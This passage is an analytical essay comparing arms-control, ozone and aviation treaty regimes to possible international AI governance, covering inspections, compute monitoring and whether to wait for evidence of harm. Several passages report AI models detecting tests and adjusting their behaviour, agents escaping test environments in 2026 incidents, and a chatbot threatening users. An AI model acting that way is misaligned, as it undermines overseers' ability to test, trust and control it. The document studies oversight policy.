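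Recruiting poor countries through trade restrictions alone would have been harsh, because they had caused little of the damage and wanted affordable refrigerators. The Protocol gave them ten extra years to meet the first limits, but China and India still stayed out. In 1990 the parties created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay the extra costs of compliance, such as converting factories and training repair workers. The parties budgeted $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if China and India joined, which both did.

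The parties provided a record $965 million for 2024 to 2026 but agreed on only $695 million for 2027 to 2029, and $335 million of that was carried over from earlier years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). A campaign group's estimate may be high, but if developing countries accepted limits partly in return for help, a long shortfall could make them less willing to accept further limits.

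A committee of ten parties handles non-compliance. It examines national reports and recommends a response to the full meeting. The response usually begins with advice or assistance and can extend to suspending a country's rights under the treaty. A country can also report itself, as Russia did in 1995 when it announced that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. The other parties restricted Russia's exports and linked foreign aid to its progress, and it closed its CFC factories in 2000.

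The committee depends on countries reporting honestly. Auditors check some factories, but only ones that the Fund pays to convert or close. They have no reason to visit a factory that nobody has reported.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

By 2010, every country was supposed to have stopped making CFC-11, a gas used to blow bubbles into insulating foam. Old foam would keep leaking the gas for decades, but a little less each year, so the concentration in the air should have fallen faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) used measurements at remote stations to show that the decline instead slowed by about half after 2012.

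The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown by 50%, which suggested that new emissions in the north, and not just slower destruction of the gas in the atmosphere, were slowing its decline. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases that came mainly from eastern Asia, which it had not done before 2013.

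Montzka and colleagues calculated that emissions had risen from about 54,000 tonnes a year to 67,000, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. Changes in air circulation could have made the increase appear as much as twice its true size. Leaks from old foam were unlikely to explain it, because the share of the remaining stock that leaked would have had to double over 15 years. The remaining explanation was unreported production, which would violate the treaty.

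Hawaii was too far away for measurements there to identify the source. Other researchers used stations at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, where bursts of polluted air from the Asian mainland arrive before they have mixed with the rest of the atmosphere. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* explains how they combined the readings with weather data to simulate how the gas had travelled. Emissions from eastern China, mainly around Shandong and Hebei provinces, had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year. This was at least 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. EIA investigators had gone to China soon after the first study appeared and found widespread illegal use of CFC-11 by foam manufacturers.

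Chinese authorities closed some illegal factories, The Conversation (2019) reports. By 2019 eastern China was emitting about 5,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year, less than the 7,200 it emitted before the rise, according to *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals* (2021). The timing suggests that exposure and enforcement worked. Scientists do not expect the episode to delay the ozone layer's recovery much, though they are unsure how much illegal gas remains in new foam.

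Atmospheric measurements thus showed that official reports were incomplete, which inspections of declared factories could not have done. But researchers took five years to report the rise in emissions and another year to locate its main source. They could not trace the whole rise, partly because many regions have no suitable monitoring station. CFC-11 is also easier to detect from a distance than most dangerous activities, because it has no natural source and lasts for decades in the air. Training an AI model releases nothing comparable.

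The method can fail even for gases. Atmospheric measurements imply that the world emits 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, than experts can account for, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). Experts have found no new industry that could explain the gap. At the November 2025 meeting, some delegates questioned why they should keep requesting updated reports. The parties approved up to $100,000 from cash reserves for monitoring in 2026.

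### Whether ozone was an easy case

Ozone depletion was easier to solve than most problems that need a treaty. A few companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, made about a quarter. Spray cans could use other gases, as American ones already did. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the benefits to the United States, mainly from preventing skin cancer deaths, would be more than a hundred times the costs. The United States had the most influence over the negotiations, and these benefits gave it good reason to support strict limits. It had no such reason to support Switzerland's proposal to upgrade old reactors.

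Some of this advantage came from the treaty itself. In 1987 manufacturers had no ready substitute for many uses in refrigeration and electronics. DuPont had cut back its search for one in the early 1980s, when new regulation seemed unlikely. Durwood Zaelke, who heads an environmental institute in Washington, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because they knew when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. Cheaper substitutes made the next adjustment easier to accept. Governments could start with a cut they could afford and tighten it as costs fell, without negotiating a new treaty each time.

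HFCs were a harder test, since they do not harm ozone and every country shares the benefit of cutting them. The parties still agreed to binding cuts, though some American chemical companies supported the cuts because they had newer refrigerants to sell.

The procedures have not closed every gap. The treaty exempts ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because governments expected this use to decline and very little to escape. But this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay ozone recovery by about seven years, according to a study reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The parties discussed the problem in November 2025 but postponed a decision.

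The parties have also never created an inspectorate. An adjustment could not create one, and no amendment since 1990 has given international officials the right to enter a factory. Even after scientists traced the illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, only Chinese authorities could enter and close the factories.

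## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In each of the eight episodes below, an event exposed a weakness in a control regime. The table shows how many years passed between the event and the decision that created a new power, although inspectors often had to wait longer to use it.

| Regime | Starting powers | Revealing event | New power | Legal route | Years from event to power | What remained missing |
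|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | Visits to declared sites; special inspections, hardly used | Iraq's secret programme, found in 1991 | More information and wider access | Voluntary protocol | 6 | Access in states that decline the protocol |
| Nuclear safeguards | The same, plus the protocol where accepted | Khan's smuggling network, exposed in 2004 | None | A board committee that agreed on nothing | – | Better information on nuclear trade |
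| Chemical weapons | Visits to declared sites; challenge inspections, never used | Sarin attack on Ghouta, Syria, 2013 | Naming the attacker | Two-thirds vote of members | 5 | Strong penalties |
| Biological weapons | None | Russia's admission of a secret programme, 1992 | None | Draft protocol, abandoned in 2001 | – | Inspectors of any kind |
| Reactor safety | None | Chernobyl, 1986 | Duty to report accidents | New convention | Less than 1 | Safety inspections |
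| Reactor safety | National reports and peer review | Fukushima, 2011 | None that binds | Declaration, after a failed amendment | – | Binding standards and safety inspections |
| Aviation safety | Standards that ICAO could not check | Crash on Long Island, 1990 | Audits of national regulators | Assembly decision and a standard memorandum | 8 | Penalties of ICAO's own |
| Ozone | Research and exchange of data | Antarctic ozone hole, reported in 1985 | Binding limits | New protocol | 2 | Inspectors |

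The intervals are rough because they depend on which event is taken as the start. ICAO, for example, traces its audits to a rise in accidents over several years, not to one crash. But the fastest change, the duty to report nuclear accidents, was also one of the least demanding.

### Five possible explanations

Five conditions might explain why some regimes gained powers and others did not: a legal hook (an existing rule or body through which members can act), tools ready for use, a powerful sponsor, consequences for states that refuse, and an event that discredits the old rules. The entries below are judgements. Eight cases are enough to cast doubt on a simple explanation but not to prove one.

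| Episode | Gained a power? | Legal hook | Tools ready | Powerful sponsor | Cost of refusing | Old rules discredited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Khan's network | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Ghouta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soviet biological programme | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
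| Fukushima | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Long Island crash | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone hole | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |

Members can strengthen a treaty faster if it already gives them the legal authority to act. In 2018, members of the chemical treaty could vote on naming attackers because the treaty already gave their Conference broad authority over compliance. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic*, a working paper on 647 environmental treaties, cites research that found members are more likely to amend a treaty if it has a collective body and an amendment procedure. But the paper treats these features as enabling change more than causing it, and the Fukushima case supports that view. The Convention on Nuclear Safety had an amendment procedure, and Switzerland had enough support to call a conference, but the conference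 produced only a declaration.

Governments accept a new power more easily when the tools for using it already work, but working tools are not always enough. ICAO's members had tried voluntary assessments before they agreed to compulsory ones, so they knew what an audit involved. The IAEA also had detailed reactor standards and experienced review teams, but governments refused to make the standards or the reviews compulsory. In North Korea, the IAEA's sampling exposed a false declaration, yet inspectors still could not enter the suspected waste sites.

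Support from a powerful country comes closest to separating the successes from the failures. The United States supported or at least accepted the new power in all five successes, and it opposed both the biological protocol and the Swiss amendment on reactors. But American support was not enough after the discovery of Khan's network. Voting rules also mattered. Russia and China opposed the 2018 chemical decision but had no veto, whereas the talks on the Swiss amendment worked by consensus. This pattern is discouraging for AI, because the United States opposes new global bodies and any agreement would also need China.

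Aviation and ozone were the only cases in which states lost much by refusing. The Additional Protocol reached 144 states without such a penalty, so a regime can grow without one, but the states that stay out may be the ones that most need inspecting. In the working paper on environmental treaties, treaties with more trade restrictions tended to have more amendments and attract more new members. For example, members of an Atlantic tuna convention restricted imports of fish caught by ships registered in non-member countries. Shipowners then pressed their governments to join, and Belize, Honduras, Panama and others did. Restrictions can also create companies that profit from stricter rules, such as makers of substitutes for a banned chemical. However, the finding is a correlation, and according to the paper, other researchers dispute whether the trade ban drew countries into the Montreal Protocol.

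Shocks that discredited the old rules preceded failures as well as successes. Among the failures, the Soviet programme showed that the biological treaty was not working, and Fukushima showed that reactor reviews were not working either. States accepted inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material in the early 1970s without any comparable shock. A shock seems to help most when it shows that a specific missing power would have made a difference, as Iraq's secret work in uninspected buildings did. The AI incidents of 2026 make a similarly direct case for compulsory incident reports, but a weaker one for counting chips.

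### Whether weak treaties deepen

Supporters of a weak first agreement on AI often hope that governments will strengthen it as they get used to working together. Some political scientists hold a general version of this view, known as transformationalism. They recommend inviting nearly every state, asking little at first, deciding almost unanimously and avoiding penalties. They expect participating governments to learn from one another and gradually want more cooperation.

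In *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (1998), Downs tested this advice on environmental treaties. He developed the argument further with Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom in 2000. He and his colleagues began with 50 agreements in force that the United States had signed. They used published accounts to score each one for depth, meaning how much its members had changed their behaviour since the signing. Fourteen of the agreements had all the features that transformationalists recommend. Another seven had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, and later admitted more states.

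The median strict agreement was 53% deeper than the median weak one, and nearly a third of the weak agreements seemed to have achieved nothing. The strict agreements remained deeper after the researchers controlled for size. Their membership also grew by an average of 308%, which would take an agreement from 10 members to about 41. Across all 50 agreements, deeper ones tended to have stronger enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74.

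Downs calls the depth scale crude, and the main comparison covers only 21 treaties. The sample also leaves out treaties that never took effect, so an agreement that failed at the start because its strict terms deterred too many states would not count against strictness. Governments may also accept penalties mainly when they are already keen to cooperate, in which case the comparison would overstate the effect of penalties.

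Even if the finding is right, it may not help much with AI. Downs warns that starting small works only if the first members gain substantially from cooperating with each other, and that a security agreement that leaves out the reluctant states may achieve almost nothing. The governments that called for mandatory AI testing in September 2026 could sign a strict treaty with one another, but without the United States and China it would cover little frontier development where it happens.

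Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, two American scholars of international law, doubt that penalties matter so much. In their managerial view, as Downs summarises it, governments seldom break treaties on purpose. They fall short because the wording is ambiguous, they lack money or trained officials, or the necessary changes take time. Technical help, openness and better ways to settle disputes should therefore achieve more than punishment. If the Chayeses are right, a weak AI agreement could become useful without adding penalties.

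Downs replies that negotiators often choose ambiguous wording on purpose, and that governments decide how many officials to employ. Penalties would be rare both if they were irrelevant and if they deterred nearly everyone, so their rarity doesn't settle the matter either.

The historical cases include both countries that struggled to comply and countries that cheated. Many airline regulators lacked qualified staff, and Russia announced that it would miss its deadline for ending CFC production. But Iraq, Syria and the Soviet Union hid weapons programmes. AI could produce both problems. A company that loses control of an agent in a badly configured test may need better procedures, while a government that leaves a data centre off its declaration probably understands the rules and is breaking them deliberately.

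The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade of 1947 began weak and grew much stronger. At first, a government that lost a dispute could veto the ruling. Negotiators ended that veto in the 1990s, and rulings now take effect unless every member agrees to reject them. Downs sees this as evidence that governments want stronger enforcement as they cooperate more deeply. But the change took almost half a century, and members could withhold trade benefits from one another throughout.

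Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, questions the advice to start small. The argument for starting small is that excluding reluctant states can make an agreement deeper. Suppose eleven countries pollute the same sea, each prefers a different common limit, and members choose one limit by majority vote. If all eleven join, the sixth-strictest preference wins, because five countries want a stricter limit and five want a looser one. If only the five countries that want the strictest limits join, the third-strictest preference wins, so the limit is tighter.

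Gilligan shows that the advantage disappears if negotiators can set a different limit for each member, because adding a reluctant country no longer forces the others to relax their limits. The Montreal Protocol came close to this by cutting each country's consumption from its own earlier level. It took effect with only 29 states and the European Community, but together they accounted for 82% of the world's CFC consumption, so the number of members may matter less than how much of the problem they control.

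An AI agreement could vary some duties in the same way, for example by requiring more frequent inspections in countries with more chips. A rule that dangerous models must stay disconnected from outside networks would be harder to vary. If one country applied that rule loosely, an escaped model could cause damage in all the others.

### The treaties that few people study

Researchers learn most about eventful treaties, such as those that led to a major reform or a public failure. A treaty that governments signed and then forgot leaves few records and attracts few historians. The eight episodes here have the same bias because they come from six well-known regimes. They can show how a treaty grew, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

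Some of the forgotten treaties are still in force. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* borrows the term "zombie" institutions for those that have become disconnected from the problem they were meant to solve. Governments have never amended a 1950 convention on protecting birds or a 1973 agreement on polar bears, and a 1993 convention on preventing major industrial accidents had stayed at 18 parties for ten years. A treaty may go unamended because it is adequate, but if most weak agreements stagnate, the ozone treaty makes their chances look much better than they are.

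Studies of large samples reduce this bias but measure success imperfectly. The working paper counts amendments and new members, but governments can amend a treaty many times without helping the environment. Downs measured changes in behaviour, and his result is less gloomy than it first sounds. About ten of the 14 weak agreements seem to have achieved something, though that is a much lower standard than gaining inspectors. Both samples consist of treaties, while most AI agreements are voluntary declarations and commitments, which may be even easier to forget.

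### What carries over to AI

Several writers have considered an "IAEA for AI", an international body that would inspect data centres and test advanced models. Two of them differ mainly in emphasis. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, supports the idea but argues that it would not be enough to prevent international crises. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, values the information inspectors provide but warns that enforcement depends on the major powers.

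Private companies develop most frontier AI, and the chemical manufacturers, airlines and CFC producers in the earlier cases were often private too. Treaties bound their governments, which then had to regulate the companies. An AI treaty could work the same way if governments had the power to regulate AI companies. In the United States, however, the September 2026 accord on company controls is voluntary, so auditors who examined the government's supervision, as ICAO's auditors do in aviation, would find few binding rules to check.

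Governments may also know less about AI companies than about their own weapons programmes. Brundage imagines a company disabling a safety feature because it was slowing an effort to automate AI research. The company might not tell its own government, let alone an international body. Sometimes the company itself doesn't know what has happened, as in the Hugging Face attack, so even a duty to report would not always produce an immediate warning.

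Whether inspectors could find hidden AI work depends on what they are looking for. Large data centres are visible and expensive. Brundage thinks the supply of computing power is easier to monitor than nuclear supply, because there is only one ASML and only one TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, while nine countries have nuclear weapons. The comparison is uneven because it sets chip suppliers against weapon owners, but a few suppliers could still tell inspectors where many chips went. Brundage expects inspectors could track the ten largest data centres and ten most capable models fairly easily, but would find the top hundred or thousand much harder to track.

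*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assesses 20 technical methods for monitoring and controlling chips. Some already work. Cloud companies' billing records show who used how many chips and for how long, and infrared images can reveal the heat of an undeclared data centre. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests. But those tests assumed a cooperative cloud company, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a developer trying to disguise its work.

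Software that detects AI training with 95% accuracy could still give inspectors many false alarms. Suppose a country runs 1,000 large computing jobs, 20 of which train AI models, and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would flag 19 of the 20 training jobs, but also 49 others, such as climate simulations. Inspectors would have to investigate all 68 to find the 19.

A finished model is much harder to track than the data centre used to train it. Nuclear accounting depends on finding missing material, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors could correctly count every chip in a building and still not learn that an employee had carried out a copy of the model on a small drive.

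Inspecting AI also poses a problem that nuclear and chemical inspectors do not face, because some recent models can detect a test and adjust their behaviour. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, argues that even full access to a model's internal data and training records does not solve this problem. In his view, oversight requires an overseer who can judge the thing being overseen, and frontier AI is starting to undermine this. He offers his conclusions as hypotheses, based on one analyst's ratings of six arrangements.

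Commercial secrecy looks more manageable. Rost contrasts frontier models with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Its workings are a trade secret, but experts could assess them if a court ordered disclosure. The chemical treaty already protects companies' secrets during inspections. AI developers would need stronger protection, because someone who copied a model would have the whole product, while a visitor to a drug factory might pick up clues about a process.

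Inspectors could reduce that risk by testing a model on the developer's own computers. Ansari also describes a proposal for cloud companies to measure each customer's chip use without looking at the customer's data or code. This would show whether a company had exceeded a compute limit, but not whether its model was dangerous. Getting some of the most useful information would therefore still require access that companies have good reason to resist.

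The biggest political difference from nuclear safeguards is who would have to accept inspection. The United States and the Soviet Union could support nuclear inspections that fell mainly on other countries. An AI regime would have to inspect the United States and China, because most frontier development takes place there. Wasil cites disputes about other countries in which the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran and Russia protected Syria in the Security Council. The United States or China would presumably defend its own laboratories at least as firmly.

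The strongest states have accepted inspections before. The superpowers began inspecting each other's missile sites in 1988, and the chemical weapons treaty's inspection rules apply to all its members. In both cases each side wanted the other to give up weapons. The United States and China have less reason to give up AI, which they also expect to make them richer. Brundage sees some common ground, since hardly anyone wants AI systems to escape control or to make biological weapons easier to build. He thinks governments could agree on minimum safety and security standards and check everyone who has very large amounts of compute. But he adds that inspectors could not tell governments how to respond to a country that broke the rules.

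### Six years, or eighteen doublings

The IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol six years after inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret programme. If the length of the tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it will double 18 times in six years, to about 262,000 times its starting length.

The four-month rate comes from work by METR, an American research organisation that measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), estimated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a 50% success rate, gave a doubling time of 89 days since 2024 and about 196 days since 2019. Over six years, the faster METR rate would bring about 25 doublings and the slower one about 11.

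The 18 doublings are not a forecast. A model that could do one-hour tasks at the start would end up doing tasks that take a person about 130 years of full-time work, and it is hard to imagine a single task that long. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tests, so it could reliably track only the first four doublings. Progress could also slow, and a model's danger does not rise in direct proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

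The Iraqi case also took longer than some others. At the same rate, there would be little more than one doubling in the five months from Chernobyl to the notification convention, and seven in the 28 months from the report of the ozone hole to the Montreal Protocol.

How much the delay matters depends on the rule. A right to enter data centres would remain useful however capable the models became, but numerical limits go out of date sooner. The EU's AI Act applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a number that officials can update but that does not rise automatically. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate it would grow about 4,000-fold in six years, so a limit meant for a few exceptional models could end up covering many ordinary ones.

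The technology for inspection may take as long to develop as the treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need between 18 months and four years to develop chips that securely measure their own use, and then another four years to get enough of them into data centres. Governments that waited for an agreement before paying for this work could have to wait for the treaty and then for the chips.

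Violations of an AI agreement could also happen much faster than violations in other regimes. Nuclear experts use "breakout time" to mean how long a country would need to build a bomb once it decided to, and the 2015 agreement with Iran aimed to keep this at about a year. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though he stresses that nobody knows and that the worst activities may take months. Under the chemical treaty, a state accused of cheating can keep inspectors outside a suspected site for four and a half days.

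## Should states wait for evidence of harm?

AI models have been improving faster than most treaties grow, so states that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm. But if they act before they understand a danger, they may entrench measures that don't work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma".

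Treaties make the dilemma worse because they are harder to correct than national laws. A parliament can repeal a bad law within months. A 1974 text exempted countries with little nuclear material from most inspections, and it was still in force in 15 of them fifty years later.

### The case for waiting

Early rules may target the wrong danger. If governments had agreed in 2023 to limit the compute used to train AI models because they feared larger models, the limit might have done nothing about the Hugging Face attack, which began in badly isolated tests. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council, "You cannot govern a technology you do not understand", as a former OECD official recalls in IPS Journal.

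*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several versions of this argument to answer them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill on the risks of advanced models partly because he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep their existing rules until researchers know AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors take a milder position and would demand strong evidence only for "highly committal" policies, those that are costly or hard to reverse.

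The usual reply is that governments can correct rules as they learn. The ozone treaty began with limits on eight chemicals and later added many others. Nuclear inspection rules were slower to change. The limits on access that industrial countries negotiated in 1970 and 1971 still restricted inspectors twenty years later, when Iraq was hiding its weapons programme. Adopting a rule early is therefore less risky if the treaty includes an easy way to change it.

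Rules can also delay benefits, such as new medicines or cheaper services. Even Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel-winning economist whose forecast is among the most cautious, expects AI to raise productivity by around 0.5% over ten years, which is a small gain but a lot of money across the world economy. How much of that gain a treaty would put at risk depends on its terms. A cap on training could delay useful models, while a duty to report break-ins would delay very little.

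Another worry is that large companies will shape the rules to keep out new competitors. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI scientist who now runs his own company, considers this a bigger concern than human extinction. A firm with thousands of employees can afford auditors and lawyers more easily than a start-up. Governments could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to companies that train the most expensive models. Waiting wouldn't remove the influence of large companies. After an accident, governments would probably be in a hurry, and they would need information that only those companies have.

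### Crises as openings for agreement

The last argument for waiting is that governments may be unable to agree on strong rules before a crisis, so trying early could waste effort or produce a treaty that the main AI powers ignore. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the London research institute Chatham House, explains why agreement is so difficult. The United States sees no reason to limit its companies through a treaty when it could regulate them itself. China can't accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training methods. Middle-sized countries worry more about getting access to AI than about restricting it.

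Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis could break this deadlock because it makes the harm of inaction visible and weakens those who would normally block a decision. But the opportunity is brief, since attention moves on and the usual opponents regain influence. They identify four conditions for using it well. People must see the event as a shared crisis and not an isolated failure, and somebody must have accepted authority to lead the response. Leaders must also have existing laws or institutions to act through, and the main players must have compatible interests.

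The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. Banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, and experts understood how the trouble spread. Governments worked through central banks, finance ministries and the G20. They tightened capital requirements for banks and turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules, even though the crisis had hurt them too.

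The WannaCry attack of May 2017 had a smaller effect on policy. Malicious software locked more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, forced British hospitals to cancel appointments and cost the country's health service £92 million. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally, which Wilkinson and colleagues attribute to the lack of any institution with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure.

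The AI incidents of 2026 looked more like WannaCry than the financial crisis. The known harm fell on a few organisations, experts disagreed about what had gone wrong, and no international body had authority to act. Wilkinson and colleagues published their paper in March, before the incidents, and their four conditions would have predicted a weak international response.

A former chief of staff at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, is more optimistic. Writing in IPS Journal, the former official argues that governments can create institutions quickly when they want to, citing the International Energy Agency, founded after the oil shock of the 1970s. But the agency's founders were oil-importing countries that feared the same shortage, and they didn't have to persuade a rival to open its laboratories, as states negotiating an AI agreement might.

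Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to draft agreements, train staff and open diplomatic channels before a crisis. They warn that if the world waits without preparing, it will probably get rules that are "badly designed and prone to failure". Their paper supports the view that strong rules may have to wait for a crisis, but it also supports building a weak regime now.

### The case against waiting

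Some harms can't be undone. If a company publishes a dangerous model for anyone to download, no later treaty can recall all the copies. The ozone layer, by contrast, can recover because the damaging chemicals eventually leave the atmosphere.

Sceptics can answer that the possibility of irreversible harm doesn't justify controls by itself, because almost any new technology might do some permanent harm. Governments also need to know how likely that harm is. According to Casper and colleagues, the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it meaningless to estimate the probability of disaster from highly capable AI, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. They recommend a noncommittal approach. But a government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide what to do, and choosing no controls makes sense only if it thinks the risk is low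 or the controls wouldn't work.

A disaster may also come without a smaller accident first. Casper and colleagues point out that the space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and that this record helped persuade engineers to neglect safety warnings. A long period without serious AI accidents would likewise be weak evidence that a much more capable model is safe.

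*Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is now less reason to assume, as early writers on AI safety often did, that a dangerous system would seem fine until it was too late. One reason is that models are improving unevenly and may fail visibly at some tasks before they become very dangerous. The incidents of 2026 support that view, but they don't guarantee a warning before every kind of harm. For example, an AI-designed disease could spread before anyone knows where it came from.

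Even a clear warning may come too late if governments have no inspectors to send. They would have to hire specialists, develop tests and agree on who may enter a data centre. Britain committed £100 million over two years when it founded its AI institute in 2023, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major private laboratories spend in a week. Within five months of Chernobyl, governments had agreed on a duty to report nuclear accidents, but that duty did not require trained inspectors.

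Casper and colleagues add that a demand for strong evidence can keep governments from obtaining it. In 2023, Microsoft released an AI chatbot that sometimes threatened users. The company fixed the problems but never published a report on their causes, so researchers learned less from this harmless failure than they might have. If the proof of danger is in companies' records, officials who wait for proof before requiring companies to disclose such failures may wait indefinitely.

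Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can test whether a model will insult someone, but they can't easily test how millions of copies will change a labour market or an election. Policies based only on existing evidence will tend to neglect harms that are difficult to study.

Casper and colleagues also note that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries asked for more research to delay regulation. They complain that the article by Bommasani and colleagues did not list commercial affiliations for five of its 17 authors. The article later acknowledged that some affiliations were unlisted but did not say what they were. Readers should know about such interests, but an argument for caution about regulation can be right even if a tobacco company once made a similar one.

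### Rules that produce evidence

Much of this dispute concerns rules that restrict what companies may do. Casper and colleagues call these substantive regulation and contrast them with process regulation, which governs how companies work and what they must record. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts on the packet is a process rule. They accept that poor understanding of the danger can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules help governments understand the danger.

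They list 15 process measures, including registers of advanced models, independent risk assessments, whistleblower protection and compulsory incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, while the United States had adopted only one, a government institute for AI safety.

Reports could lead to harsher rules later, but Casper and colleagues argue that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers, which is how evidence-based policy should work. They also consider the burden small, since the leading developers had already promised some of the most demanding items on the list, such as risk assessments.

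This is convincing for a national law, but they are too quick to call the burden of registration "practically negligible" if the rule is international. A list of a country's largest data centres could help a rival plan an attack or judge its military strength. The United States rejected biological inspections partly because declarations might have exposed weaknesses in its defences. A company's report on how its agents escaped a test could also show criminals how to attack someone else. An international body would have to protect what it received, and states would probably hold some information back.

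Reporting duties keep more options open than most rules do. Suppose states agree to report serious AI incidents for three years. If the reports show only minor faults, governments need not add further rules. If the incidents become more dangerous, governments will have better evidence to justify inspections. A ban might be much harder to reverse, since companies would have moved their investments elsewhere. Doing nothing also closes some options, because the records of an unreported incident may be gone by the time someone asks for them.

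### The warning-shot debate

People who favour waiting often expect a warning shot to persuade governments. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), Nate Soares argues that it probably won't, based mainly on the response to COVID-19. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI.

In early 2021, Soares was advising people worried about AI to try to improve government policy on pandemics, as practice for the harder problem of AI. He focused on gain-of-function research, in which scientists study a pathogen by altering it in ways that can make it more infectious or deadly. COVID-19 had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. Yet when he wrote in October 2022, governments were still funding such research, and the world was nowhere near banning it. His argument requires only that the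 pandemic showed how much damage a new pathogen could do, not that COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

Soares thinks a ban on gain-of-function research should have been much easier than controlling AI. Few people profit from the research, and its danger is easy to explain. AI companies have enormous commercial interests, and the case for expecting a catastrophe from AI is more abstract. If governments did not ban gain-of-function research after a real disaster, he sees little reason to expect them to control AI after a near miss.

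Readers of the post challenged the comparison. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, called COVID-19 only one example and said that a government can handle one task well and still fail badly at an easier one. He suggested that this might leave perhaps a 10% hope of a sane response to AI, which is a weak rebuttal. Other readers cited the bans on CFCs and chemical weapons and the slow spread of nuclear weapons as cases where governments had done better.

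Those cases share a weakness. One reader recalled that the researcher Anders Sandberg had found that things are easy to ban "as long as nobody really wants to have them". CFCs had substitutes, and chemical weapons were of limited use against a modern army. Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because many governments had reason to want them. But in that case the superpowers were mainly putting pressure on other countries, whereas with AI the strongest countries would have to restrain themselves.

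Another reply was that governments might take useful measures for their own reasons. The United States, for example, already restricts China's access to chips and treats AI as a matter of national security. Such measures could slow some developers without an international agreement, though they could also make an agreement with China less likely.

Some readers also questioned why Soares judged a warning only by its effect on governments, since it might persuade companies to be more careful or researchers to work on safety. The events of 2026 partly support their objection. According to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, Anthropic paused training in late July and built a tool to block its models' attempts to escape their tests. OpenAI promised stricter requirements and better isolation. These steps may prevent the same accident from happening again, but no outsider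 had the right to check them.

Research on natural disasters gives Soares broader support than a single pandemic can. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) compared 85 countries over eight years. They found that countries with more disasters, or with more deaths and greater losses, generally did no more than others to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. This held after the researchers accounted for national income, earlier policies and the type of disaster.

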